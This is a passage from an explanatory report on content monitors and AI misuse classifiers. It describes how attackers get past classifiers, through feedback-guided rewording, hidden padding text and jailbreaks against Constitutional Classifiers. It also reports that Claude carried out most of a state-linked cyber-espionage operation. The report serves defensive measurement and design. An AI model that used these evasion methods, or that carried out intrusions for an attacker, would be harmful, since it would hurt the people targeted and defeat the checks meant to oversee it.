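If harmful messages become more common, a message with a given score is more likely to be harmful than before. Bayes' theorem gives the correction, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives for classifiers in general. With p for the old probability, r₁ for the old base rate and r₂ for the new one, the new probability is

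p × (r₂ / r₁) / [p × (r₂ / r₁) + (1 − p) × (1 − r₂) / (1 − r₁)]

It is easier to calculate with odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

In the example, the number of harmful messages triples and the number of harmless ones stays the same, so each message's odds of being harmful triple. A message with a 50% chance of being harmful has odds of 1. Its new odds are 3, or a 75% chance.

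The formula works only if harmful messages still look like the old harmful ones and harmless messages like the old harmless ones, a condition that AI-written input breaks. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives a medical example where the condition holds, a disease that becomes more common but shows itself in the same way.

In the table, 48% of flags were right at the start, which is odds of 9,000 to 9,900. The formula triples those odds and predicts a precision of 73% at the end, but the true figure is 55%. The formula assumes that a harmful message is still 90 times as likely as a harmless one to be flagged (90% against 1%). For AI-written messages the ratio is only about 27 (80% against 3%), so a flag is weaker evidence than it used to be. For the first change, the formula predicts no drop in precision because the base rate stayed at 1%, but precision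 fell from 48% to 30%.

*Shift Happens* (2021) explains why no general formula can correct for an unknown change in the relationship between a message's features and its label. The old data don't contain the information needed for the correction, so somebody has to label new messages.

Estimating the new base rate from the monitor's own scores can go wrong for the same reason. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, compared two ways of doing it in simulations. The first, like the formula above, assumes that harmful and harmless items each keep the same spread of scores as before. The second assumes that each score still corresponds to the same probability of harm. With a weak classifier and the wrong assumption, one estimate was 98% when the true rate was 33%, and another was 24% when the true rate was 60%. With a strong classifier, the wrong assumption caused errors of only 3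 to 7 percentage points. AI rewriting can violate both assumptions at once.

Wu and Resnick also describe an efficient way to choose which items to label. If 1% of messages are harmful, a random sample of 2,000 would contain only about 20 harmful ones. In their simulations, they sampled up to 200 items from each of ten score bands and weighted each band by its share of the traffic. For a monitor of rare harm, the lowest band needs many more than 200, because it contains most of the messages and each missed harmful message in the sample represents many others. An operator who wants separate results for AI-written messages needs enough labels in each band for both AI-written and other messages.

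### Choosing the new threshold

Once the scores are calibrated again, the threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is λ times as bad, flagging a message with probability p of harm has an expected cost of 1 − p, and allowing it has an expected cost of λp. Flagging is therefore cheaper whenever

p > 1 / (1 + λ)

If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. It doesn't depend on the base rate, because calibrated scores already reflect it. With the same weighting, the errors of the monitor in the example are as bad as 19,900 false alarms at the start and 74,800 at the end.

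The same calculation can show that a monitor isn't worth using. Hu reports that OLMo-2-7B is the best of the tested models when harmful content is rare and the two errors count equally. At a base rate of 1%, its error rates imply that it would misclassify about 10% of messages, while a monitor that never flagged anything would misclassify 1%. OLMo-2-7B would be better than no monitor only if a miss were at least 21 times as bad as a false alarm. The benchmark items are deliberately difficult, so OLMo-2-7B's false positive rate is probably lower on ordinary messages.

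### Separate thresholds for AI-written text

If a monitor behaves differently on AI-written messages, an operator might set a separate threshold for those messages. The main objection is that this penalises people who use AI for help with language, such as someone who asks a chatbot to correct messages they drafted in a second language. Gilbert observes that people accused of using AI are often learners of English or people with disabilities, which makes the objection more serious.

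A single threshold can also penalise honest people whose messages are AI-written. In the example, their false positive rate is 3%, against 1% for everyone else, so they receive three-quarters of the false alarms although they send only half of the harmless messages. A higher threshold for AI-written text would reduce this penalty, and a lower one would increase it.

Both choices have a price. Suppose that a higher threshold for AI-written messages would cut their false positive rate to 1% and their detection rate to 60%, and that a lower one would raise these to 8% and 90%. After the attackers' extra 20,000 messages, the results would be:

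| Threshold for AI-written messages | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 10,500 | 9,900 |
| Same as for human-written messages | 5,500 | 19,800 |
| Lower | 3,000 | 44,550 |

With the higher threshold, honest chatbot users get the same treatment as other people, but the monitor misses almost twice as many harmful messages as with a single threshold. With the lower threshold, it wrongly flags 39,600 honest AI-written messages.

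Calibrating the scores separately for each group and then applying one threshold treats equally risky messages equally, which seems fair, but it would also flag more messages from honest chatbot users because scammers use the same tools. After the attack, 4.8% of AI-written messages are harmful, against 1% of human-written ones, so the odds of harm are five times as high. If the wording and everything else are equally suspicious, a message with a 20% chance of harm when a person wrote it has a 56% chance when an AI did. No choice of threshold removes this conflict. When one group has a higher base rate, an imperfect monitor can't in general have the same error rates for both groups and also give them scores that indicate the same risk.

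To use separate thresholds, the operator must also know which messages are AI-written. The open detector that flagged 28.5% of old bilingual web pages could assign many people who write in two languages to the AI group, even if they have never used a chatbot.

The case for measuring AI-written messages separately is therefore much stronger than the case for giving them separate thresholds. If the false positive rate is higher on AI-written messages, retraining the monitor with harmless AI-written examples addresses the cause and doesn't require guessing who wrote each new message. Until that is done, a higher threshold for automatically removing AI-written messages is easier to defend than a lower one, provided that people review messages that score between the usual threshold and the higher one. A lower threshold is reasonable for choosing which messages to review, if there are enough reviewers,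 because a mistaken flag then delays a message rather than deleting it.

Attackers can exploit any difference between the thresholds for AI-written and human-written messages. A scammer can have a chatbot polish every message if the monitor is more lenient on AI-written text, or ask it for typing errors and uneven grammar if the monitor is stricter.

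## Attackers who generate variants, and signals that do not depend on wording

Scammers used to need time to reword a message so that it stayed under a monitor's thresholds. A language model does this in seconds, so attackers can change their wording about as fast as a monitor can check it. Operators therefore need some signals that stay the same when a message is reworded.

### What a variant costs

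For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent test emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's phishing-awareness training. For some recipients, language models wrote a message based on public information about that person, at a cost of about $0.03 per email. On average, 10.0% of these recipients clicked the link, compared with 3.9% of those who got a generic email. Generic emails did about equally well whether a person or a model had written them, so the gain came from personalisation, not smoother prose. Emails that people had personalised by hand had a 24.2% click rate, but they take far longer to write.

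At that price, the attack is affordable even against a very good filter. Suppose an attacker spends $300 to write 10,000 such emails and the filter blocks 99% of them. The other 100 arrive, and about ten people click. That works out to $30 per click, little compared with what a successful fraud can earn.

Attackers who can easily generate variants can also learn from the filter. If a filter catches 90% of the variants of a message and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 variants gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. In practice the misses cluster, because variants from one model share a style, as with PhishingV3 and DeepSeek's emails. Clustering makes feedback more useful to the attacker, since one success can reveal a whole style that the filter misses.

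Defenders learn more slowly than attackers. He and Loh's fraud labels took weeks to months to arrive. If attackers change their style every two weeks and labels take six weeks to arrive, each retraining uses attacks that the most careful attackers dropped a month earlier. Retraining still helps against less careful attackers, who keep using old material.

### How far feedback can take an attacker

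Shen and colleagues, who built the HateBench test of hate-speech classifiers, also measured how well those classifiers withstand deliberate evasion. They took 120 AI-written hateful posts that Perspective, Moderation and TweetHate had all caught, then used software to alter each post repeatedly, guided by the classifier's responses. The most effective of five methods got 96.6% of the posts past Perspective, 97.4% past Moderation and 97.5% past TweetHate.

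Feedback seems to have mattered more than generation. When the researchers only prompted models to write hate speech that was harder to detect, some of it got past the weaker classifiers, but Moderation and TweetHate could still detect it.

Some of the altered posts were no longer hateful. In a small sample, people judged that 73% to 93% of the most effective method's output was still hateful towards the same group, depending on the classifier. Counting only those posts, the success rates are roughly 71% for Perspective, 84% for TweetHate and 90% for Moderation. A stricter run, which left the words for the targeted group unchanged, preserved the hate in at least 95% of cases. Counted the same way, its success rates were about 81%, 95% and 92% respectively. The headline figure of 97% is therefore somewhat too high, but the classifiers are still vulnerable to these attacks.

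The experiment gave the attacker more information than most platforms do. The most effective method needed between 207 and 329 queries per post on average, and each query returned the classifier's numerical score. A social platform normally shows only whether a post stays up, and an account that submits 200 near-copies of one post is easy to notice. When Shen and colleagues refined posts against an imitation of each classifier and sent the real one only the finished version, the success rate fell to between 21% and 51%. Training the imitations also required the real classifiers' answers to thousands of posts, and Shen and colleagues recommend that platforms watch for such bursts of similar queries.

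An operator can make it harder for attackers to learn which variants pass by keeping scores private and limiting near-identical submissions. Ideally, the limit applies across linked accounts, since an attacker can spread attempts over many of them. These precautions don't protect an operator who runs an unmodified public classifier. For example, TweetHate is open source, so an attacker can download it and test variants without anyone noticing.

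Other features of the experiment may understate the present risk. The tests covered only English and used models that are now old. Paraphrasing whole posts with a small language model needed only 11 to 19 queries and succeeded 82% to 94% of the time, though it often removed the hateful content. A current model would probably preserve the meaning better.

### Text that only the monitor reads

An attacker can also leave the visible message alone and add material around it. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails of this kind between April and July 2026. The recipient saw an urgent offer of expiring reward points or a gift card, but the email also contained a long invisible passage, such as a story or project notes.

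Older filters score an email by its share of suspicious words. If 10 of an email's 20 words are suspicious, the share is 50%. If an attacker adds 400 harmless words, it drops to 2.4%. A language model can also be misled by this padding if it receives the email's source code without being told which text the recipient will see. AI lets attackers easily generate different padding for every email, so there is no repeated passage to match.

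The million attacks Barracuda counted were ones it had detected, so the figure doesn't show how many emails got past other filters. The defence is fairly simple in principle. The monitor should judge the text as displayed and treat the hidden text separately, so that the padding becomes evidence against the sender. According to Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, hidden content is far more common in spam and other email threats than in legitimate mail. But legitimate newsletters sometimes hide a line of preview text, so a monitor should consider how much text is hidden and whether it relates to the visible message.

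### The phishing campaign of August 2025

One case from Microsoft shows which signals can still help detect an attack when both the wording and the code are new. On 18 August 2025 the company detected phishing emails coming from a small business's hacked account. Each looked like a notice that somebody had shared a file. The sender and the visible recipient had the same address, and the real targets were in the hidden BCC field.

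The attachment's name suggested a six-page PDF, but the file was an SVG, a picture format that can contain working code. Opening it sent the browser to a page with a CAPTCHA, a test that checks that visitors are human. Microsoft blocked the campaign at that point. It thinks the next page would have been a fake sign-in form for stealing passwords.

These attackers disguised their malicious code as business data, rather than encrypting it as attackers often do. The file contained an invisible chart of business performance and a long string of words such as "revenue" and "shares". A script converted the words into instructions when the file opened. A filter searching for known malicious code would have found little.

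Microsoft's analysts suspected that an AI had helped, and asked the company's own AI assistant, Security Copilot, to examine the file. It found five traces of AI authorship:

- long, descriptive names with random endings
- a more elaborate structure than the task needed
- generic comments in formal business language
- a thorough but formulaic disguise
- technical declarations that served no purpose in the attack

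An AI therefore probably wrote the file, but this is unconfirmed. The evidence is one model's assessment of its style, and nobody has published an account from the person who made the file.

The filter didn't need to settle the question. Microsoft lists the signals that it used:

- an email addressed to its own sender, with hidden recipients
- an SVG file with a name that imitated a PDF
- a redirect to a domain already linked to phishing
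- the presence of disguised code, whatever the disguise
- a website that tracked visitors' sessions and collected details of their browsers

AI authorship left these signals intact because most of them come from things the attack needed: an account to send from, many recipients and a site under the attackers' control. A new email, which a model can write in seconds, doesn't change a known phishing domain's record. The elaborate disguise also gave the filter something to detect, because there is little reason to conceal code in an ordinary shared document.

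Microsoft also suggests using the AI traces themselves as signals. These are weaker than the others because an attacker can ask a model for plainer code, and honest programmers use the same models. Training on these traces could also teach a monitor the shortcut that made Su and colleagues' fake-news classifiers unreliable.

The campaign was small and aimed mainly at American organisations, and one of the five signals depended on a domain that was already known. Microsoft also chose to publicise a success, so the case shows why such signals can work but not how often they fail.

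*Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights*, also from Microsoft, offers better evidence that infrastructure is hard to replace. In early March 2026, Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit disrupted the infrastructure behind Tycoon2FA, a service that supplies criminals with phishing tools. Emails linked to the service fell 92%, from an average of 15.1 million a month in the second half of 2025 to 1.2 million in June 2026. If servers and domains were as easy to replace as wording, the volume should have recovered within weeks. Some of the service's customers may have moved to competitors, so phishing as a whole could have fallen much less.

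### Whether AI is erasing behavioural signs too

Proofpoint, another company that sells email filters, is less optimistic about behavioural signals. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) reports its argument that attackers used to save effort by reusing templates and infrastructure, which left patterns that filters learned to detect. Filters also learned to detect odd timing, awkward language and requests that didn't fit a conversation. Attackers no longer need those shortcuts because AI makes the extra work easy.

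Proofpoint's main example is an attacker who contacted more than 30 estate agents at one company, writing to each from a different account, about a different property and in different words. The attacker opened with ordinary questions, such as whether a viewing was possible that week, and ended every conversation by asking the agent to join a video meeting. The meeting link in one conversation began at a genuine google.com address before forwarding the visitor to an unrelated site, so it passed reputation checks. The mailboxes were real, but each sender was writing for the first time, so the filter had no earlier behaviour to compare the messages with.

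This is good evidence that a filter can fail if it judges each sender separately, but weaker evidence about AI's role. The article's argument for that role is that a model could write 30 different enquiries in seconds, but writing alone could not supply 30 working mailboxes. Some of the fading signals on Proofpoint's list, such as clumsy language and repeated templates, are also properties of the text, which Microsoft's filter didn't rely on. The article cites an FBI count of more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, but that figure doesn't show which signals failed.

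The attack was still unusual when viewed across the whole company. Thirty strangers had steered their conversations towards the same request. In one thread, the meeting invitation arrived 13 minutes after an enquiry sent at 2:58 a.m. A monitor that compares conversations could find this pattern, much as Google's SAFE looks for common behaviour across video channels. But it could do so only after several conversations had reached the request, so it would not protect the first few agents.

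Proofpoint's approach is to identify what the sender wants the recipient to do. An attacker can reword that request but can't leave it out. However, the monitor has to interpret text again, so the same rewording and padding may still work against it. An opening question about a viewing also contains no harmful request, and genuine customers ask for video meetings too. Intent is probably most useful combined with the link's destination, because a request to join a meeting is ordinary unless the link leads to an unrelated website.

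Each company's account supports the kind of product it sells, and neither gives a detection rate or a false positive rate. An operator can get more relevant evidence by running the monitor on recent confirmed attacks and harmless messages from its own traffic, removing one group of signals at a time, and measuring how both rates change. If the detection rate falls sharply without the text features, the monitor depends heavily on text, which attackers can change for a few cents.

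### Watermarks and signed metadata

AI companies can also mark what their models produce. A reliable mark would replace much of the guesswork about which messages are AI-written.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains a method based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A language model often has several suitable next words and normally picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. Readers notice no difference, but anyone with the key can check whether a text's word choices match the key unusually well.

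A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose a text has 30 places where either of two words would work equally well, and the key determines which one is used. Watermarked text matches the key at all 30 places. Unrelated text matches at about half, and would match at all 30 only about once in a billion texts. If somebody rewrites a third of those places, about 25 matches remain, and unrelated text would match that many only about once in 6,000 texts. With just 12 places and a third of them rewritten, about 10 matches remain. Unrelated text would match that many about once in 50 texts, which makes the test useless for a monitor that reads a million messages a day.

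Factual passages and code leave a model fewer choices of wording, so they carry a weaker watermark. Completely rewriting the text removes the watermark. The watermark's key can identify text from only one company's models.

Images and other files can carry signed metadata, a note attached to the file that records how the file was made or processed. Anthropic uses C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing programs also use. The signature makes the note hard to forge, but taking a screenshot or converting the file to another format can remove the note.

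#### What a mark proves

A detected watermark shows that a company's model probably processed the content, but not who had the idea, who wrote the first draft or what happened to the text afterwards. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that content may carry a detectable mark even if Claude only proofread it. Anthropic's explanation adds that light proofreading may change too few words to register. A translation carries a full watermark because Claude chooses every word. An honest message that Claude translated from Portuguese may therefore be more strongly marked than a scam whose grammar Claude corrected.

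A missing watermark proves very little, because the text may be human-written, too short or heavily edited, or may come from a model that adds no mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists watermark support for all its current models and many older ones, but warns that six older models may not mark text reliably under unusual settings. Czybik and colleagues wrote their phishing emails with open models on their own computers. A criminal who does the same can choose a model without a watermark, and avoids AI companies' account monitoring.

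Marks will therefore identify honest users more reliably than attackers. A monitor that treated marked text as suspicious and unmarked text as safe would penalise people who had hidden nothing and help those who had removed the mark.

Watermarks are more useful for measurement. They could give an operator a minimum estimate of the AI-written share, with fewer of the language and template errors that affect AI-text detectors. Signed metadata can support a claim that a picture is genuine. An insurer could invite customers to submit damage photos with the camera's signature intact, which honest customers have a reason to keep. The insurer would still need another process for customers whose phones or apps don't preserve the signature.

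#### The EU's marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

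凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, mentions exceptions to the duty for systems that only assist with editing and don't substantially change the input, and for systems that the law authorises to detect or prevent crime. It also reports that Poland's AI enforcement office, the first such national body in the EU, began work on 28 October, and that common technical standards for marking are still unfinished.

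The code of practice is voluntary, although the duty itself is law. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the code normally requires two layers of marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text under 200 tokens needs no mark.

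That exemption covers much of the text a monitor reads. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, puts 200 tokens at roughly 150 words. The newsletter also cites one of the code's drafters, who said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. The scam job ad, the fake review and the insulting reply would usually fall below the limit.

The other obstacle is that an ordinary spam-filter operator can't count on getting access to a watermark detector. Anyone can check a file for Claude's signed metadata, but Anthropic's text-watermark detector is in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and to selected businesses that must check their own Claude outputs. PLMJ, a law firm, reads the code as restricting watermark detection in plain text to specialists.

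Checking is also laborious because fact-checkers have to upload a picture to each AI company's system by hand, according to IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media. Under the code, companies must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared detection service. Until then, an operator should record any marks it can read but not base decisions on them.

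### Choosing signals by what they cost to fake

The table ranks signals roughly from easiest to hardest for an attacker to fake or avoid. The last column lists harmless cases that can look the same, because even a signal attackers can't avoid is a poor one if many honest people trigger it.

| Signal | What an attacker must do | Harmless cases that look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Write a new prompt | Honest posts written with a chatbot |
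| AI style or an AI mark | Rewrite the text or use an unmarked model | Honest translations |
| Sender authentication | Use a new domain or a hacked site | Most ordinary mail also passes |
| Hidden text or disguised code | Give up the disguise | Newsletters with preview text |
| Account age and history | Wait, or steal an established account | New customers |
| Shared devices, servers or payment details | Obtain separate ones for each identity | Families and offices |
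| The final request and its destination | Give up the gain or move to another channel | Real invitations and password resets |
| Records that someone else holds | Complete a real transaction or corrupt the record | Cash payments and clerical errors |

Sender authentication deserves its low ranking because scammers can pass it using their own domains. The emails in Barracuda's report came from domains set up for DKIM, a standard for checking which domain signed an email. PiMRef's check is harder to pass because it tests whether the domain belongs to the organisation that the email names. An attacker who has hacked that organisation's own account can pass both checks.

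The price of an account or domain also depends on how quickly the operator blocks it:

cost per message = cost of the account or domain / messages sent before it is blocked

Suppose a domain costs $10 to register and set up. If the attacker sends 1,000 emails from it before it is blocked, the domain adds one cent to the cost of each. If the attacker sends only 20, it adds 50 cents, about 17 times what Czybik and colleagues paid for the text. Blocking domains sooner can therefore make an attack more expensive even if the monitor gets no better at judging wording. Blocking a domain also stops every variant sent from it at once, but risks blocking honest users if the domain belongs to a hacked business.

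#### How often to retest and retrain

A reasonable starting point is to retest wording-based signals every month and whenever a popular new model comes out. Each test should include new variants, as well as a fixed set so that results can be compared from month to month. Retesting signals based on accounts and infrastructure every three months is probably enough, unless attackers find a new way to obtain accounts. Checks against outside records mainly need retesting when the records or the process change.

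A monthly test can detect only large declines if the operator has few labels. An operator needs about 150 confirmed harmful items in each period to distinguish a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 70% from chance, and about 1,500 for a fall from 80% to 77%. A team that confirms 150 items a month can therefore notice a sudden fall to 70% within a month, but would need about ten months of labels for each period to confirm the smaller decline. Rerunning a fixed test set each month doesn't solve this problem, because the set doesn't reflect changes in what attackers send.

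Some warning signs appear before anyone has labeled the messages. Many similar messages scoring just below the threshold may mean that somebody is testing the monitor. A new domain that contacts many unrelated accounts, or a sudden rise in hidden text, also justifies an early check.

Operators should retrain the monitor when they measure a failure, not only on a schedule. Shen and colleagues recommend adding AI-written examples and deliberately altered ones to the training data. When a new attack is confirmed, an operator can generate variants the same day, have people check that they are still harmful, and train on them without waiting for attackers to send them. The training data also needs harmless AI-written messages, and some older attacks so that the monitor still detects them. Before the new version goes live, the team should run it beside the old one on current traffic and check a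 sample of the messages that the two versions classify differently. If the same failure returns after each retraining, adding a signal from lower in the table is likely to help more than adding more examples.

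## Screening prompts and outputs at AI companies

AI companies run classifiers that look for misuse by users. These check the user's request, the chatbot's reply as it is generated, and other requests from the same account that week. If someone uses a chatbot to write a scam, the company therefore has a chance to notice before the scam is sent, whereas a spam filter can detect it only afterward. Detecting misconduct by the model itself is a separate problem.

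### Where the classifiers sit

A classifier that screens prompts can block a request before the model writes anything. But its decision is based on what the user asks, and a student and a poisoner may ask the same question about a toxin.

An output classifier scores what the model writes. Chatbot users expect replies to appear word by word, and the company can't take back what they have already read, so the classifier has to score each reply while it is still incomplete and stop it if the score gets too high.

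Monitoring an account over time adds facts that no single exchange contains, such as the number of requests, their timing, the network addresses and the means of payment. It is slower because a pattern takes time to build. Some leads come from outside the company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources as the ways the company learns of misuse.

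### Classifiers trained from written rules

The best-documented misuse classifiers are Anthropic's. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about permitted and forbidden content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden. The researchers turned the rules into classifiers as follows:

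1. A model without the usual safety training wrote prompts covering everything on the list, with harmful and harmless replies.
2. Other software translated, paraphrased and varied these examples.
3. A model generated new jailbreak attempts from descriptions of known ones.
4. The researchers added harmless material collected by contractors.
5. They trained one classifier on prompts and another on replies. After every token, the reply classifier estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful.

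To cover a new danger, the company can edit the rules and generate new examples, without waiting for real attacks to label.

One of the two systems behind the 2025 results was a prototype tested by human attackers. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for bounties of up to $15,000. No single report contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in practice.

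A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, was practical. It blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts that used techniques it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, and required 23.7% more computing. Because the human testing was done on the prototype, it provides little evidence about this version. The low refusal rate applies only to the later version.

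One apparent success in the human test resulted from a software error. The system sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error.

#### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made three changes. They replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt, because some replies look harmless on their own. They put a classifier that needs little compute in front of one that needs more, so that only suspicious exchanges reach the second. They also made the first classifier a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the thousands of internal numbers the model computes for each token as it writes, and converts that sum to a probability of harm.

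The probe costs almost nothing, because the model has to compute those numbers anyway. The saving follows from a simple formula:

cost = cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

Without a probe, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The probe passed on 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055, an eightfold saving that matches the one the researchers report.

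Checking every token increases the risk of a false alarm, because a single high score stops the reply and a long reply has thousands of tokens. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the raw scores of the probe and the classifier, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

The table compares the four systems. A serious jailbreak is one that got useful answers to more than five of eight test questions.

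| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost reduction is large and well supported. The gain in security is less certain, because testers found only one serious jailbreak in the last system. If that system were no better than the two-stage system without a probe, they would still have found at most one about 48% of the time. At the 2025 design's rate, they would have found at most one about 12% of the time. The bounty programme was also a limited test, since expert attackers outside it found universal jailbreaks against the two-stage system without a probe, though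 they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the previous year's 0.38%, but their own copy of the older design refused only 0.073%. Most of the drop therefore came from something other than the new techniques, such as different rules, thresholds or traffic. The last system refuses slightly more than the two before it.

Still, people attacked this system for an estimated 1,736 hours, and it refuses few enough requests to be usable, which wasn't true of the prototype. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. That figure includes correct flags, so the system wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of traffic. Most flags could still be mistakes. If one exchange in 100,000 sought help with such weapons and the system caught them all, it would flag 500 exchanges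 in a million, and only 10 of those flags would be correct.

### When AI writes both the training data and the traffic

Training on AI-written examples is an advantage for screening replies, because live replies are AI-written too. Both the harmful and harmless examples include AI-written text, so the classifier can't use AI style as a shortcut the way Su and colleagues' fake-news classifiers did.

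This is less clear for prompts. Models wrote the harmful prompts in the 2025 training data, while contractors supplied some of the harmless material. If the contractors wrote it themselves, AI style became a weak sign of harm, and the classifier may give slightly higher harm scores to harmless prompts from software agents. An operator could check by having people and agents write prompts for the same harmless tasks and comparing how often the classifier flags each group's prompts. The published 0.05% figure covers all traffic together, so it can't show whether the classifier flags agents' prompts more often.

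A model also writes only the dangerous requests its instructions lead it to. A test set written from similar instructions will have the same gaps, so the classifier will look better than it is, as Pangram's open detector did on familiar data.

Sharma and colleagues also used an AI model to grade the replies, comparing each with a checklist of dangerous details. The most successful attackers mainly exploited this checklist, for example by getting very long replies that happened to match many items. This made the classifiers look worse than they were, but grading errors could as easily make them look better. People should therefore read a sample of the graded replies, including those graded harmless.

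Live traffic and human attackers provide evidence that doesn't depend on a model to define an attack. Cunningham and colleagues set the exchange classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but at the same threshold it flagged 0.038% of live traffic. The guard models' calibration also varied between datasets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making the training data more like live traffic, which would also help with the difference in flag rates.

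Live traffic needs labels, however, and a new classifier trained on an older one's labels may repeat its mistakes. The probe learned from a larger classifier's scores, yet its ranking of attacks agreed less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also blocked more attacks than combining the two classifiers. A monitor that reads different signals can evidently make somewhat different mistakes, even after similar training.

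### Prompts written by agents

Much of what these classifiers screen now comes from software agents, which use a model to carry out a task in many steps. Agents' prompts differ from people's in ways that affect each kind of monitor.

The most obvious difference is volume. In the largest copying campaign described below, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests on the busiest day. That is roughly one request per account every 100 seconds, day and night, a rate no person would keep up but a shop's customer-service software might.

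Agents' prompts are also more uniform, because software often fills in a template. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. One such prompt is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same ability, suggest that somebody is collecting training data.

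A person's prompt may be one sentence, while an agent may send instructions, files, the results of earlier steps and notes from previous sessions. A harmful instruction can be a tiny part of this text, and a harmless job can contain alarming material, as when a security agent reads a malware report. Cunningham and colleagues cut conversations to 20,000 tokens when they compared probes with other classifiers. Agents' sessions can be much longer, so those results may not apply to agents.

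Agents that divide up their work are the hardest problem for a classifier that reads one exchange at a time. One agent may plan a large task and give the parts to others. A request to list a company's public web servers, or to explain an error message, is routine in honest work and also useful in a break-in.

It helps to evaluate an account's requests together. Suppose the odds that an account is attacking someone are 1 to 10,000, and each of its requests is twice as common in attacks as in honest work. One request raises the odds to 2 to 10,000. Ten requests, if each is independent evidence, multiply the original odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which gives a probability of about 9%. That justifies a human review but not a ban.

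The calculation overstates the evidence because the requests aren't independent. Honest security testers work through much the same steps as attackers. They differ in having the target's permission, which the prompts can't prove, so the company may have to verify who the customer is. If the requests come through different accounts, the monitor first has to link the accounts.

### What the companies' threat reports describe

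Companies publish some of the cases they find. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the best known of these reports, describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation by itself. Paul, Weiss summarises the report in a legal memo, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*.

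According to National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*, Anthropic responded to the attack by banning the accounts involved, notifying the affected organisations, adding classifiers, and updating its detection systems to recognise patterns linked to AI-driven misuse. It was still developing tools for early detection. Its existing safeguards had therefore not stopped the attack at the outset, even though the attackers used Anthropic's own model.

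Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one case, Chinese-speaking operators used a lead agent to split the work of scouting and exploiting networks among many other agents running in parallel. The operation saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions. Such notes help an attack continue, but if an agent loads them into a prompt, a classifier can examine the plan.

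Other attackers used stolen API keys, the passwords software uses to access a model. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month on keys stolen from paying customers, and the hacker's traffic blended in with theirs. Account age and payment history help little in such cases, because they belong to an honest customer. A change in how the key is used may be a better sign of theft. If a key for a school's homework helper is suddenly used to scan foreign government servers, it has probably been stolen.

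Another case involved a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users. The wording of the messages was of little use for detecting it, because flirtatious messages aren't a sign of fraud by themselves. Most of the accounts were connected to known proxy networks, which resell access and hide who is using it. Anthropic reports that its general checks for account abuse often catch accounts like these.

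#### Copying a model through its answers

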